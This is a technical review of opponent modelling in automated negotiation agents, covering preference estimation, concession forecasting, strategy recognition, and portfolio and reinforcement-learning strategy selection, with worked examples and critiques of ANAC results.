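If agents exchange messages as well as offers, a statement such as "delivery time matters most to us" can reveal a preference before any concession does. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) adds such statements to Hindriks and Tykhonov's model. A language model extracts from each message the issue or option it is about and whether the sender is for or against it. Under a given hypothesis, the probability of a statement in favour of an issue is that issue's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The method multiplies this by the probability of the accompanying offer and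 applies Bayes' rule as before.

In the buyer's example, the seller's opening offer is uninformative, but if the seller says with it that delivery matters most, the probability that this is true rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The method assumes that such statements are broadly truthful. If the seller falsely said with each of its first two offers that price mattered most, the buyer would estimate the probability that delivery matters more at 0.37 after the second offer, compared with 0.70 from the offers alone. The method also treats the offer and the message as independent evidence, so a message that only explains an offer counts as new evidence.

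Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six parties. Another 18 were acceptable to five, including the two with a veto. All the agents used GPT-4.1, and each method went through 500 negotiations. When all six agents used the same method, the results were as follows:

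| Method | Agreement among all six | Agreement among at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, offers and messages | 62% | 89% |
| Bayesian, offers only | 56% | 92% |
| No explicit preference model | 37% | 76% |
| Language model estimates the scores directly | 32% | 69% |

Messages increased the share of unanimous deals but slightly reduced the share acceptable to at least five parties. When only the party leading the negotiation modelled the others, messages barely changed the rate of unanimous agreement, which was 46% with them and 45% without.

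The most accurate estimates didn't reliably bring the best outcomes here either. The leading party's mean squared error was 159 with offers and messages, 163 when the language model estimated the scores directly, and 189 with offers only. The direct estimates were nearly as accurate as the best ones but led to the fewest agreements when every party used them.

### Forecasting concessions

Even a buyer that knew the seller's preferences exactly would have to work out when the seller will concede. The buyer can assume that the seller follows a known formula, such as the time-dependent curve, and use regression to find the parameters that best fit its offers. This is harder when the seller's deadline is private. A seller whose demands fall by 0.01 per round could reach a minimum of 0.6 at round 40 or 0.3 at round 70, and its first 40 offers would be the same in either case.

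Hardliners are especially hard to predict from their early offers. Suppose the original seller uses the hardliner's curve with e = 0.2, falling from 1 to 0.3 over 40 rounds. Its second-best outcome is worth 0.8, so it repeats its opening offer until its target drops below 0.9, which happens at round 28. With e = 0.1, it would make its first concession at round 33. Through round 27, both versions make the same offers as a seller that will never concede, so no method can distinguish the three sellers from those offers alone.

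Time-series methods don't need a formula for the opponent's strategy. IAMhaggler2011, which came third in the 2011 final, used Gaussian process regression to predict how much the opponent would offer later in the session, and set its own concession rate accordingly. The prediction for a future turn is a weighted combination of the opponent's earlier offers. The weights are determined by the kernel, a function that specifies how closely offers at different turns are related. Gaussian process regression also calculates how uncertain the prediction is.

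*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (Buron, Guessoum and Ductor, 2019) applies this to factoring, in which a company sells its unpaid invoices at a discount to get cash sooner. The parties have no fixed deadline, so a strategy based on the time remaining would not work. The agent draws possible future offers from the forecast and uses them to simulate how the negotiation might continue after each of its possible moves. The forecast's accuracy depends heavily on the kernel. In 25 sessions between ANAC finalists, the average distance between predicted and actual offers was 17.8 with the best kernel and 43.3 with another common one.

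Other forecasters use neural networks trained on earlier sessions. An early one in Baarslag and colleagues' survey predicted the opponent's next offer from its last five. Neither this network nor Buron and colleagues' Gaussian process uses the agent's own offers, which is a problem when the opponent is a matcher. If a buyer and a matching seller have both held firm for 20 rounds, the forecast will be that the seller continues to hold firm, which is correct only if the buyer doesn't concede. The buyer therefore can't use the forecast to predict what would happen if it changed its strategy. Baarslag and colleagues call this a moving target problem, because the agent is trying to learn about behaviour that its own decisions affect.

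Some methods take the agent's own behaviour into account when predicting the opponent's. One method in the survey makes one prediction from the passage of time and another from the opponent's responses to past concessions, then weights them by how strongly each factor seems to influence the opponent. Florijn, Tijdeman and colleagues forecast both sides' bids to estimate how an unfinished negotiation will end. The agent can then look for an alternative deal or report its progress to the person it represents.

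### Estimating what the opponent will accept

If the opponent accepts any offer it prefers to the one it would make next, a forecast of that next offer also predicts which offers it will accept. Otherwise, an agent can estimate acceptance probabilities from offers that this opponent or similar ones made or accepted in the past, assuming that opponents would accept anything they had proposed themselves. Some methods give more weight to recent offers, since an opponent may accept a deal near the deadline that it would have refused at the start.

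These probabilities help an agent decide how much to demand. Suppose the buyer estimates that the seller would accept 100 with three weeks with probability 0.6, and 100 with two weeks with probability 0.3. The offers are worth 0.7 and 0.85 to the buyer. If the buyer expects to end up with 0.35 after a rejection, the first offer has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.56. The second has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.50. But if the buyer expects 0.6 after a rejection, the values are 0.66 and 0.675, and the second offer is slightly better. So to choose well between offers, the buyer also needs a forecast of the rest of the session.

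### Recognising a known strategy

An agent that has met many opponents before can try to identify which strategy it is facing, instead of predicting each offer. *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* trains neural networks to identify an opponent's strategy from a pool of ten. Eight are ANAC finalists from 2014 to 2017, one is a simple Boulware agent and one makes random offers. The recognising agent always uses the Nice Tit-for-Tat strategy, and each session has a limit of 100 rounds.

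For each round, the network receives estimates of what both sides' offers are worth to each side, the changes since the previous round and the type of move the opponent made. A concession, for instance, lowers the opponent's own utility and raises the other side's, while a selfish move does the reverse. When the opponent's preferences are unknown, a frequency model estimates its utilities. A recurrent layer, which reads the rounds in order and carries information forward, condenses these inputs into 64 numbers. The network combines these numbers with statistics for the session so far and gives each strategy a probability. The method uses separate networks for different stages of the session.

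In one experiment, the opponent's preferences came from a set that had appeared in training, but the agent didn't know which of them applied. The networks identified the following percentages of opponents correctly, where random guessing would achieve 10%:

| Negotiation problem | Outcomes | After 20 rounds | After 60 rounds | After 80 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery | 18 | 26.9 | 42.9 | 50.6 | 81.4 |
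| Car | 240 | 35.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 93.1 |
| Tram | 972 | 39.7 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 98.7 |
| University | 11,250 | 53.8 | 71.2 | 72.9 | 94.2 |
| Average | | 39.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 | 91.9 |

Accuracy jumps in the last 20 rounds, probably because most of the finalists hold out until then. That is too late to adapt within the session, though the result could be useful the next time the two agents meet. Small problems are harder because strategies have less room to differ. With 18 outcomes, an opponent that never returns to an earlier offer can change its offer at most 17 times, so at least 82 of its 100 offers repeat the one before.

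Accuracy was lower in unfamiliar conditions. After 60 rounds, it ranged from 19% to 61% when the opponent's preferences were absent from training, and from 22% to 58% when the negotiation problem was new. Some of these errors may not matter much, since confusing two similar hardliners might not change how the agent should respond.

The networks can only assign an opponent to one of the ten strategies in the pool, so they will misclassify any opponent that uses another one. They also learned how these strategies respond to Nice Tit-for-Tat. An agent that bargained differently would provoke different responses and need its own training data.

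### ChargingBoul

A much simpler classifier helped the agent ChargingBoul finish second for individual utility in ANAC's 2022 negotiation league, in which agents met the same opponents repeatedly. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes how the agent updates a frequency model of the opponent's preferences after each offer and classifies the opponent's strategy from their previous session. Because it waits until a session is over, the agent doesn't have to classify a strategy from early offers that all look alike.

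The classification relies on two numbers. To calculate the unique bid index, ChargingBoul splits the opponent's offers into an earlier and a later half. If the later half contains more distinct offers, it adds 1 to the index and repeats the process on that half. The average utility index works in the same way but compares the average value of the offers to ChargingBoul. A unique bid index of at least 5 marks the opponent as Boulware. Otherwise the opponent is a hardliner if the average utility index is 2 or less, and a conceder if it is higher. (Here "hardliner" has the narrower meaning of an opponent that hardly concedes at all.)

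Against a Boulware opponent, ChargingBoul sets the exponent of its own concession curve to

e = 0.2 · 2^(5 − UBI)

where UBI is the unique bid index. The later the opponent started to make new offers last time, the longer ChargingBoul now waits. The hardline seller from the forecasting example, with its first concession at round 28, has an index of 5 over the full 40 rounds, if the later half gets the extra offer whenever a list has an odd length. ChargingBoul would therefore use e = 0.2, which is exactly the seller's own exponent.

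If there is still no deal near the end, ChargingBoul lowers its minimum from 0.5 to 0.3 against a Boulware opponent. With an index of 5, this happens in the last 3% of the session. To help limit how one-sided a late deal can be, ChargingBoul repeats the opponent's best earlier offer only if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by its preference model's estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. It makes no such concession to hardliners. Shymanski reasons that a failed negotiation hurts hardliners more over a tournament, since they do well only by exploiting opponents that give in.

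ChargingBoul averaged 0.724 in the 2022 league, 0.001 behind the winner. One competitor had a bug that prevented most of its agreements, and in an unofficial rerun with the bug fixed, ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. Its rank depends on the other entrants, though. In a later test by the developers of another agent, ANOTO, it came tenth with 0.62. ChargingBoul also ranked first in a version of the 2022 tournament in which the agents had no learning mechanisms, so its default strategy of conceding late may explain more of its success than its opponent model does.

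## Choosing a strategy for each opponent from a portfolio

ChargingBoul has one strategy and adjusts it between sessions. An agent can instead have several complete strategies, called a strategy portfolio, and choose one before each session. Computer scientists call this algorithm selection. It has worked well for solving logical formulas, where different programs are fastest on different formulas.

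A setting is a combination of an opponent and a negotiation problem. To build a strategy selector, the designer runs every strategy in the portfolio in many training settings, records the utility each strategy earns, and describes each setting by numerical features. A machine-learning method is then trained on these records to predict a setting's most successful strategy from its features. When the agent enters a new setting, it calculates the features and uses the strategy the selector picks. The selector can adapt only to what the features describe, so if they describe only the problem, it will pick the same strategy for that problem against a conceder as against a hardliner.

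### Meta-agents and bandits

In *Algorithm selection in bilateral negotiation*, Ilany and Gal (2016) developed a meta-agent that has no strategy of its own and instead runs one from an earlier ANAC competitor. They studied two versions of the task. In the off-line version, the agent chooses a strategy before the session and can't change it. A model trained on other sessions uses features of the problem to predict how well each strategy would do, and the agent runs the one predicted to do best.

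Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022), in *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Mixed-Motive Bargaining*, later adopted six of these features. For the buyer and seller who bargain over price and delivery, they have the following values:

| Feature | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Number of issues | 2 | 2 |
| Average number of values per issue | 3 | 3 |
| Number of possible outcomes | 9 | 9 |
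| Standard deviation of the issue weights | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average utility of all outcomes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the utility of all outcomes | 0.31 | 0.29 |

All six come from the list of issues and the agent's own utility function, so the agent can calculate them before it meets the opponent. They are the same for every opponent.

In the on-line version, the agent can change its strategy over time. Ilany and Gal treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Each machine represents a strategy, and its payout is the utility the strategy earns.

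Renting and colleagues write that Ilany and Gal selected a strategy based on the negotiation problem, without considering the opponent. This is true of the off-line version, so its results are evidence for adapting to the problem but not to the opponent. The on-line version learns from the utility its strategies earn, which depends partly on the opponents it meets. But a bandit that keeps a single record for all opponents learns only which strategy works best on average. To learn which strategy suits a particular opponent, it needs a separate record for that opponent.

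In simulations against the leading ANAC agents, both versions of the meta-agent outperformed all the finalists from the most recent competition. They also made the best choice in hindsight in more settings than any finalist did. The meta-agent had been less successful in ANAC itself. According to the organisers' slides, *Automated Negotiating Agent Competition 2012* (2012), it averaged 0.565 in that year's qualifying round, while the leader averaged 0.597. It ranked between third and seventh, in a group whose scores were too close to be sure of the order.

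Kawata and Fujita kept a separate record for each combination of opponent and problem. Their agent used a bandit method to choose among seven ANAC strategies, repeating each setting 100 times. This approach needs no features, but it learns nothing about settings the agent hasn't met. Ten opponents and ten problems would require 10,000 sessions, and an eleventh problem would add another 1,000. Competitions offer much less repetition. *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* recounts that ANAC agents in 2017 and 2018 could learn from earlier sessions but met the same opponent on the same problem only six times. An agent with seven strategies could not have tried them all in six sessions.

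### One agent with thirteen parameters

Renting and colleagues point out that a portfolio of other people's strategies may include some that are poorly tuned or worse than another in every setting, and that all of them may fail in the same settings. They therefore generated their own portfolio from a single adjustable agent that *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2020) had introduced two years earlier.

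The agent has 13 parameters. Four determine when it accepts an offer. Six control a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters good candidates, which the agent uses to find offers when there are too many outcomes to check one by one. The other three determine what it offers. At time t, the agent gives each outcome ω the score

f(ω, t) = F(t) · u(ω) + (1 − F(t)) · g(ω), where F(t) = δ · (1 − t^(1/e))

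and offers the outcome with the highest score. Here u(ω) is the agent's own utility, and g(ω) is a measure of how attractive the outcome is likely to be to the opponent. One parameter chooses among five versions of g. The simplest is the opponent's estimated utility, which comes from Agent Smith's frequency model. F(t) is the weight on the agent's own utility. It starts at δ and falls to 0 at the deadline, and a smaller e delays the fall, as in the time-dependent strategies described earlier.

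Suppose the buyer uses the simplest version of g and estimates the seller's preferences correctly. It will ask for a price of 100 and delivery in one week as long as F is above 2/3, then switch to asking for the same price with delivery in three weeks. In a 60-second session, it switches after about 56 seconds with δ = 0.998 and e = 0.062, and after 59.8 seconds with δ = 0.927 and e = 0.002.

Renting and colleagues set the parameters with SMAC (Sequential Model-based Algorithm Configuration), a general tool for tuning algorithms. Their training set combined 20 opponents with 56 problems, for a total of 1,120 settings. With a limit of 60 seconds per session, testing one configuration in every setting could take almost 19 hours. They allowed 1,200 hours of computing time for each strategy, enough to test only 64 configurations this way.

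SMAC saves time by testing most configurations in only a few settings. It records the utility from each session and fits a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict utility from the parameters and the features of the setting. It uses these predictions to pick promising configurations and compares each one with the best found so far. It first tests the new configuration in one setting where it has already tested the current best. If the new configuration does worse, SMAC drops it. Otherwise SMAC tests it in two more settings, then four more, and so on. The new configuration replaces the current best if it does at least as well across all the settings where the current best was tested.

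In the 2020 study, this produced a single strategy that the agent used against every opponent. It averaged 0.795 against test opponents that SMAC had not used, compared with 0.763 for a version the researchers had tuned by hand and 0.756 for the best of the other agents in the tournament.

### Adding strategies that fill the gaps

To get several strategies that make up for one another's weaknesses, Renting and colleagues used a method called Hydra. It runs SMAC repeatedly on the same training settings and changes only the score that SMAC tries to maximise. The first run uses average utility, so it produces the single best strategy. In later runs, the score of a candidate θ in setting s is

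max{r(θ, s), r(AS(P, s), s)}

where r is the utility earned, P is the portfolio so far, and AS(P, s) is the strategy that the current selector would choose from it. A candidate therefore gains only in settings where it does better than the agent's current choice, and loses nothing by doing badly elsewhere.

For the buyer who had to choose between holding firm and conceding, Hydra's first run would choose conceding, which averages 0.55 against an equal mix of conceders and hardliners. Holding firm averages only 0.45 by itself, but its modified score is 0.70, the average of 0.9 against the conceder and 0.5 against the hardliner. A compromise strategy that earned 0.65 against the conceder and 0.4 against the hardliner would average 0.525 by itself, but its modified score would be only 0.575. Hydra would therefore add holding firm, even though it has the lowest average of the three when used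 alone.

The modified score assumes that the selector will use the new strategy exactly when it should. A real selector makes mistakes, so a strategy that scores well in Hydra can add little in practice.

Hydra produced four strategies before it stopped. In the table below, the weights on the agent's own utility follow from the formula for F(t). The last two columns give each strategy's average utility when the agent uses it in every setting.

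| Strategy | e | Weight at 90% of the session | Weight at 99% of the session | Training utility | Test utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.815 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.788 | 0.734 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.789 | 0.754 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.773 | 0.721 |

All four strategies in the portfolio are hardliners, and they differ mainly in how late they give in. One reason is that the researchers removed discount factors from the problems, so waiting carried no penalty as long as the agents reached a deal. The agent's design also limits the variety. *Strategy Configuration and Selection for Automated Negotiation Agents* (Renting, 2019), a master's thesis that tested an earlier version of the method, notes that the design leaves out behaviour-based tactics such as tit-for-tat. The portfolio therefore can't contain a strategy that matches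 the opponent's concessions.

### Describing an opponent from earlier sessions

The selector needs features of the opponent as well as the six features of the problem. The agent can't calculate these in advance, so it collects them from earlier sessions with the same opponent, usually on other problems. It measures four things in each session:

- **Time to agreement**, as a fraction of the session.
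- **Concession rate**, the measure from the analysis of the 2011 competition, now calculated from the opponent's lowest demand.
- **Average rate**, which is calculated in the same way but from the opponent's average demand.
- **Default performance**, the utility that the agent's own default strategy earned, rescaled so that its worst outcome counts as 0.

The seller in the earlier example made four offers worth 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 to itself, and the buyer's favourite outcome is worth 0 to it. Its concession rate is therefore 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and its average rate is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The average rate is half the concession rate, as it is for any opponent that starts at its best outcome and concedes in a straight line. The hardline seller with e = 0.2 doesn't move until round 28. If the session runs for all 40 rounds, its concession rate is 0.7 but its average rate is only about 0.12, far less than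 half. Comparing the two features can therefore show that a past opponent conceded late.

For each feature, the agent stores the average over past sessions and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. This gives eight numbers per opponent. The coefficient of variation needs at least two sessions, so the agent uses strategy 1 in its first two sessions with any opponent and starts adapting after that. It updates the eight numbers only from sessions in which it used strategy 1, because the opponent might behave differently against another strategy.

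The concession rate and the average rate depend on the opponent's utility function. The researchers used the true function when they trained the selector, but in a tournament the agent has only its frequency model's estimate, so the selector's features are less accurate than they were in training.

The researchers built the selector with AutoFolio, which tries different prediction methods and tunes them with SMAC. AutoFolio normally checks its choices by cross-validation: it sets aside a tenth of the training settings, fits a selector to the rest and tests it on the part it set aside. This gave misleading results because the same opponents and problems appeared in both parts. The researchers instead divided the opponents and the problems into four groups each, which made 16 blocks of settings. When they tested a selector on one block, they left out the six others that shared its opponents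 or problems and fitted the selector to the remaining nine. This made the test fair but left only 56% of the data for fitting.

### The tournament

The training opponents had competed in ANAC from 2014 to 2016. The 16 test opponents were 14 agents from 2017 and two versions of Ilany and Gal's meta-agent, from 2012 and 2013. The test used both sides of 14 problems, which gave 28 roles to play. One of the problems, EnergySmall-A, was also in the training set, so the test wasn't completely separate from training.

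The agent chose among strategies 1, 2 and 3. Renting and colleagues left out the fourth because it had not improved the selector's results in training. Every agent met every other on all 28 roles, and the researchers repeated the tournament ten times, for 38,080 sessions in total. The adaptive agent came first with an average utility of 0.788. The 2012 meta-agent was second with 0.752, the 2013 version third with 0.746, and the best of the 2017 agents fourth with 0.741.

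The researchers also ran their agent with strategy 1 alone:

| | Strategy 1 only | Selector with three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's utility | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| Opponent's utility | 0.560 | 0.627 |
| Distance from the Pareto frontier | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| Distance from the Nash bargaining solution | 0.385 | 0.314 |

The agent's opponents earned more too, so it didn't gain at their expense. The most likely explanation is that it reached more deals. A failed session leaves both sides with nothing and usually far from the Pareto frontier, and strategy 1 hardly concedes until the last fraction of a second. Against an opponent that concedes just as little, an agent that can choose a slightly softer strategy can avoid the deadlock that left the two HardHeaded agents with nothing on the Energy problem.

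### How much came from choosing

Renting and colleagues present the 6.2% improvement from 0.742 to 0.788 as the benefit of using a portfolio instead of the single best strategy. But strategy 1, their baseline, was the best only on the training set, and strategy 3 alone scored 0.754 on the test set. The adaptive agent's gain over strategy 3 is 0.034, or 4.5%. The remaining 0.012 of the reported gain is there because strategy 1 was not the best fixed choice for the test opponents and problems.

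The researchers could not have known before the test that strategy 3 would do better, so 6.2% is a fair estimate of what they gained over the agent they would otherwise have entered. But the value of adaptation should be measured against the best fixed strategy, so 4.5% is the better estimate of it.

A second test suggests that the gain may be smaller. The researchers assumed that the agent already knew its opponents, and collected the features beforehand by running ten sessions with strategy 1 in the test settings. They then measured the selector's average utility for portfolios of different sizes and compared it with an oracle selector, which always picks the best strategy in the portfolio:

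| Strategies in the portfolio | Oracle, training | Selector, training | Oracle, test | Selector, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.784 |

With three strategies, the selector averaged 0.776, only 2.9% more than strategy 3 alone. Oddly, the same selector did better in the tournament, where it had to learn about its opponents as it went along, and Renting and colleagues don't explain why. Differences of about 0.01 between the two tests, including the apparent loss from adding strategy 3 to the portfolio, are probably not worth interpreting.

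Most of the potential gain comes from the second strategy. Adding it raises the oracle's test score by 0.082, while the third and fourth add only 0.008 each. Strategy 2 is weaker than strategy 1 on average, but it concedes earlier than any other, so it probably reaches a deal in many settings where strategy 1 doesn't.

With three strategies, the selector captured 90% of the oracle's advantage over strategy 1 on the training set but only 38% on the test set. Renting found the same pattern in the 2019 thesis, where a portfolio of four strategies gave 86% in training and 42% in the test. He concluded that the selector was overfitted, meaning it had learned details of the training settings that didn't carry over to new ones.

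That earlier experiment used a different portfolio and partly different test opponents, including simple conceders and hardliners. The single best strategy in training was also the best in the test, so choosing the baseline in hindsight would not change the comparison. Selection raised average tournament utility by 3.3%, from 0.793 to 0.819, while perfect selection would have reached 0.870. Both tournaments suggest a gain of roughly 3 to 5% over the best fixed strategy in the portfolio, less than half the gain from perfect selection.

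The oracle's score also somewhat overestimates what any selector could achieve. Strategies and opponents behave partly at random, so an oracle that picks the best measured result benefits from luck. If two strategies were equally good in a setting and each measured average had a standard error of 0.02, picking the higher one would overstate the achievable score by about 0.011 on average.

### Adapting to the opponent or to the problem

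The selector uses features of both the opponent and the problem, so its gain could come from adapting to either. For example, if holding firm earned 0.9 on one problem and 0.4 on another against every opponent, while conceding always earned 0.6, holding firm would be the best fixed strategy, averaging 0.65. A selector that used only the problem features could hold firm on the first problem and concede on the second, averaging 0.75, and adding opponent features would not raise that average.

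Researchers could separate the two effects by training one selector on problem features and another on opponent features, then comparing both with the full version. Neither the 2022 study nor the 2019 thesis did so. The 2020 study comes closest, because it ran SMAC three times with features and three times without. The strategies found with features averaged 0.789 to 0.795 in the test, compared with 0.760 to 0.779 for those found without them. But SMAC received either all the features or none, and it used them to find one fixed strategy, not to choose among several.

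Some evidence suggests that the opponent features describe the opponent. Renting calculated how much each feature varied across opponents and across problems. The average concession rate had a standard deviation of 0.217 across opponents and 0.064 across problems, and the other averages also varied more across opponents. The selector could therefore distinguish opponents to some extent, but its choices might still have depended mostly on the problem.

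Other results suggest that the problem matters a good deal. The 2012 meta-agent, which had no information about its opponents, came second in the tournament, ahead of every agent from 2017. It used a different portfolio from the winner, so the 0.036 gap between them doesn't measure the value of knowing the opponent. In the 2011 competition, choosing the best finalist for each opponent, regardless of the problem, would have gained only 0.022 over the best fixed strategy. In the 2022 test, an oracle that chose among three strategies for each combination of opponent and problem gained 0.078. The two studies used different agents and problems, but the larger gain is what one would expect if the best strategy depended heavily on the problem.

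Renting and colleagues suggest that their agent use the features of the problem to choose a strategy until it has learned about the opponent. The agent already knows these features but ignores them in its first two encounters with an opponent. This change would require a selector that uses only those features, and comparing its results with those of the full selector would show how much the information about opponents adds.

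## Switching strategy during a session

The selector in the previous section needs at least two earlier sessions with an opponent before it can adapt, and ChargingBoul needs one. An agent that meets an opponent only once has to identify it while they bargain. Shymanski lists adjustment during a session as future work for ChargingBoul.

### Acting early or waiting

An agent that waits to switch strategy has more evidence about its opponent but fewer rounds left to use it. *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* showed, using neural networks, that this evidence can arrive slowly.

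Suppose the right counter-strategy is worth 1 point to an agent that uses it for the whole session, and the wrong one costs c points. If both effects shrink in proportion to the rounds left, an agent that switches once, at time t and with accuracy a, can expect to gain

(a − c · (1 − a)) · (1 − t)

With those networks' average accuracy in 100-round sessions, this gives:

| Switch after | Accuracy | Gain if c = 0 | Gain if c = 0.5 | Gain if c = 1 |
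|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rounds | 39.0% | 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| 40 rounds | 49.5% | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| 60 rounds | 61.7% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 80 rounds | 66.6% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Round 20 is the best of these times to switch if mistakes do no harm, but the agent should wait until round 60 if they are harmful. The formula probably undervalues waiting, because many agents make most of their concessions in the last few rounds. However, an agent that can switch again later loses less from an early mistake.

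Holding firm is usually the safer way to wait. A buyer that starts firm can still concede later, but one that in round 5 offers a price of 100 with delivery in three weeks has shown the seller that it would accept a utility of 0.7. But a firm buyer can't learn whether the seller is a matcher, because a matcher concedes only if the buyer does.

The buyer could instead make a small concession early to see how the seller responds. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) tested this kind of probing in Kuhn poker, a very simple form of poker. The agent played more aggressively in its first ten games to learn about its opponent, and lost some reward by doing so. Over all 100 games, its average reward was 0.047, compared with 0.027 for the best alternative. In a single negotiation, however, the agent has only the rest of that session to make up for what it loses by probing.

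### Training a counter-strategy for each type

Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021), in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*, built an agent that classifies its opponent and changes strategy during the session. They first trained a counter-strategy against each of a few known opponents by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error over many simulated sessions to make a neural network gradually more likely to choose actions that bring higher rewards.

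At each turn, the network receives seven numbers: the time as a fraction of the session, and the utilities of the last three offers from each side. All the utilities are the agent's own. Suppose that after four of 40 rounds, the buyer's last three offers are worth 1, 1 and 0.85 to it, and the seller's are worth 0.35, 0.35 and 0.7. The network's input is then

(0.1, 1, 0.35, 1, 0.35, 0.85, 0.7)

The input has the same length in every round and on every negotiation problem, so a network trained on one problem can negotiate on another. But the input leaves out everything before the last three rounds and includes no estimate of what the offers are worth to the opponent.

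The network outputs a target utility for the next offer, between the agent's reservation value and 1. The agent offers the outcome whose utility to itself is closest to this target. Like a purely time-dependent agent, it has no model of the opponent's preferences to help it choose among outcomes that are about equally good for itself.

A deal earns the network a reward equal to its utility, and a session without a deal earns −1. The tests count failure as 0, so this penalty makes the strategies more cautious than is best for their test scores. Suppose the buyer can take a guaranteed utility of 0.35 or hold out for 0.9. If failure counts as 0, holding out is worthwhile when it succeeds more than 39% of the time, but with the −1 penalty it has to succeed more than 71% of the time.

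The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards the network for keeping its choices somewhat random, which makes the agent harder to predict. The agent uses a fixed rule to decide when to accept an offer. Sengupta and colleagues trained every strategy on Camera, a single problem with 3,600 outcomes. The agent's utility function stayed the same throughout, while the opponent's was random.

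### Classifying the opponent and switching

A second neural network classifies the opponent from its last 20 offers, again measured by their utility to the agent. It slides small filters along the sequence to detect patterns such as a run of equal offers or a sudden drop, and gives each known opponent type a probability. Sengupta and colleagues found that adding the agent's own offers made little difference to accuracy, but they don't report the accuracy itself.

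Until the opponent has made 20 offers, zeros fill the empty places in the classifier's input. This can hide information, because the seller's favourite outcome, 120 with three weeks, is also worth 0 to the buyer. A hardline seller that repeats it until round 27 therefore gives the classifier the same twenty zeros in each of those rounds.

The agent begins with a preset strategy. The classifier runs after every round, and the agent takes the counter-strategy for the most probable type. If that strategy would accept the opponent's offer, the agent accepts. Otherwise it makes an offer based on the target

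u = Σ β_k · u_k

where u_k is the target that counter-strategy k suggests and β_k is its weight. Giving the chosen strategy a weight of 1 and the others 0 is pure switching, which is what Sengupta and colleagues tested. The rule also allows the agent to wait several rounds between changes of strategy, but they don't state the interval they used.

Another component, the reviewer, decides between sessions whether to add an opponent type. It trains a counter-strategy against the new opponent and keeps both the opponent and the strategy if the strategy earns at least 10% more against that opponent than the existing agent does. The new strategy can also replace an older one if it does at least 10% better against the older one's opponent.

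The researchers began with an opponent that makes random offers, then added a Boulware agent and a simple tit-for-tat agent. The strategy trained against tit-for-tat did so well against the random opponent that it replaced the original strategy for that opponent. The final agent recognised three types but had only two distinct strategies, so confusing a random opponent with a tit-for-tat one did not change how it bargained. A few simple types are easier to keep distinct, and *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) recommends candidate types that behave differently from one another, since an agent may never learn to tell similar ones apart.

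### How much switching contributed

Sengupta and colleagues tested the agent on 18 problems from ANAC 2013, with between 3 and 56,700 outcomes. They first compared it with seven agents that had finished at or near the top of ANAC between 2015 and 2017. Its average utility was 25% higher than the best agent's and 37% higher than the average of the seven. It outscored all seven on 13 of the 18 problems. Part of the margin may come from the scoring, because each of the seven also bargained with a copy of itself, while the new agent did not.

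In a larger comparison with 47 agents, the new agent earned on average between 11% and 139% more than each of them, and the difference was statistically significant for 30. Against 40 of the 47 opponents, it earned more than the other agents' average against the same opponent.

These margins are far larger than the portfolio selector's gain of 3 to 5%, but the baselines differ. The selector's gain is relative to the best fixed strategy in its own portfolio, whereas Sengupta and colleagues compared their agent with other people's agents. To isolate the value of switching, they would have had to run each of the two final strategies alone in the same tournament and check whether the full agent did better than both.

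The only learned strategy tested alone was the one trained against random offers, which did poorly. Adding the Boulware type improved performance, and adding tit-for-tat improved it further. But each addition brought a new strategy as well as more opportunity to switch, so the improvement could have come from either.

The reviewer later rejected all seven ANAC agents that the researchers proposed as further types, but this doesn't settle the matter. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that a sequence of Boulware, tit-for-tat and random behaviour can approximate how these agents bid. The reviewer may instead have rejected them because one of the two learned strategies works well against most opponents, however the classifier labels them.

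### Mixing the advice of several strategies

An agent can also combine several strategies at every turn instead of choosing one. Faratin and colleagues proposed taking a weighted average of the values that different tactics produce, which works for prices but not for issues such as colour. *Collective Voice of Experts in Multilateral Negotiation*, by Güneş, Arditi and Aydoğan, presents Caduceus, an agent that can handle both.

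Caduceus first repeats its own best offer for a set part of the session. It then passes each new move to a group of expert agents, and each expert recommends accepting or suggests a counter-offer. If most recommend accepting, Caduceus accepts. Otherwise, the version that won ANAC in 2016 picks an expert's suggestion at random, with more weight on the experts it trusts more.

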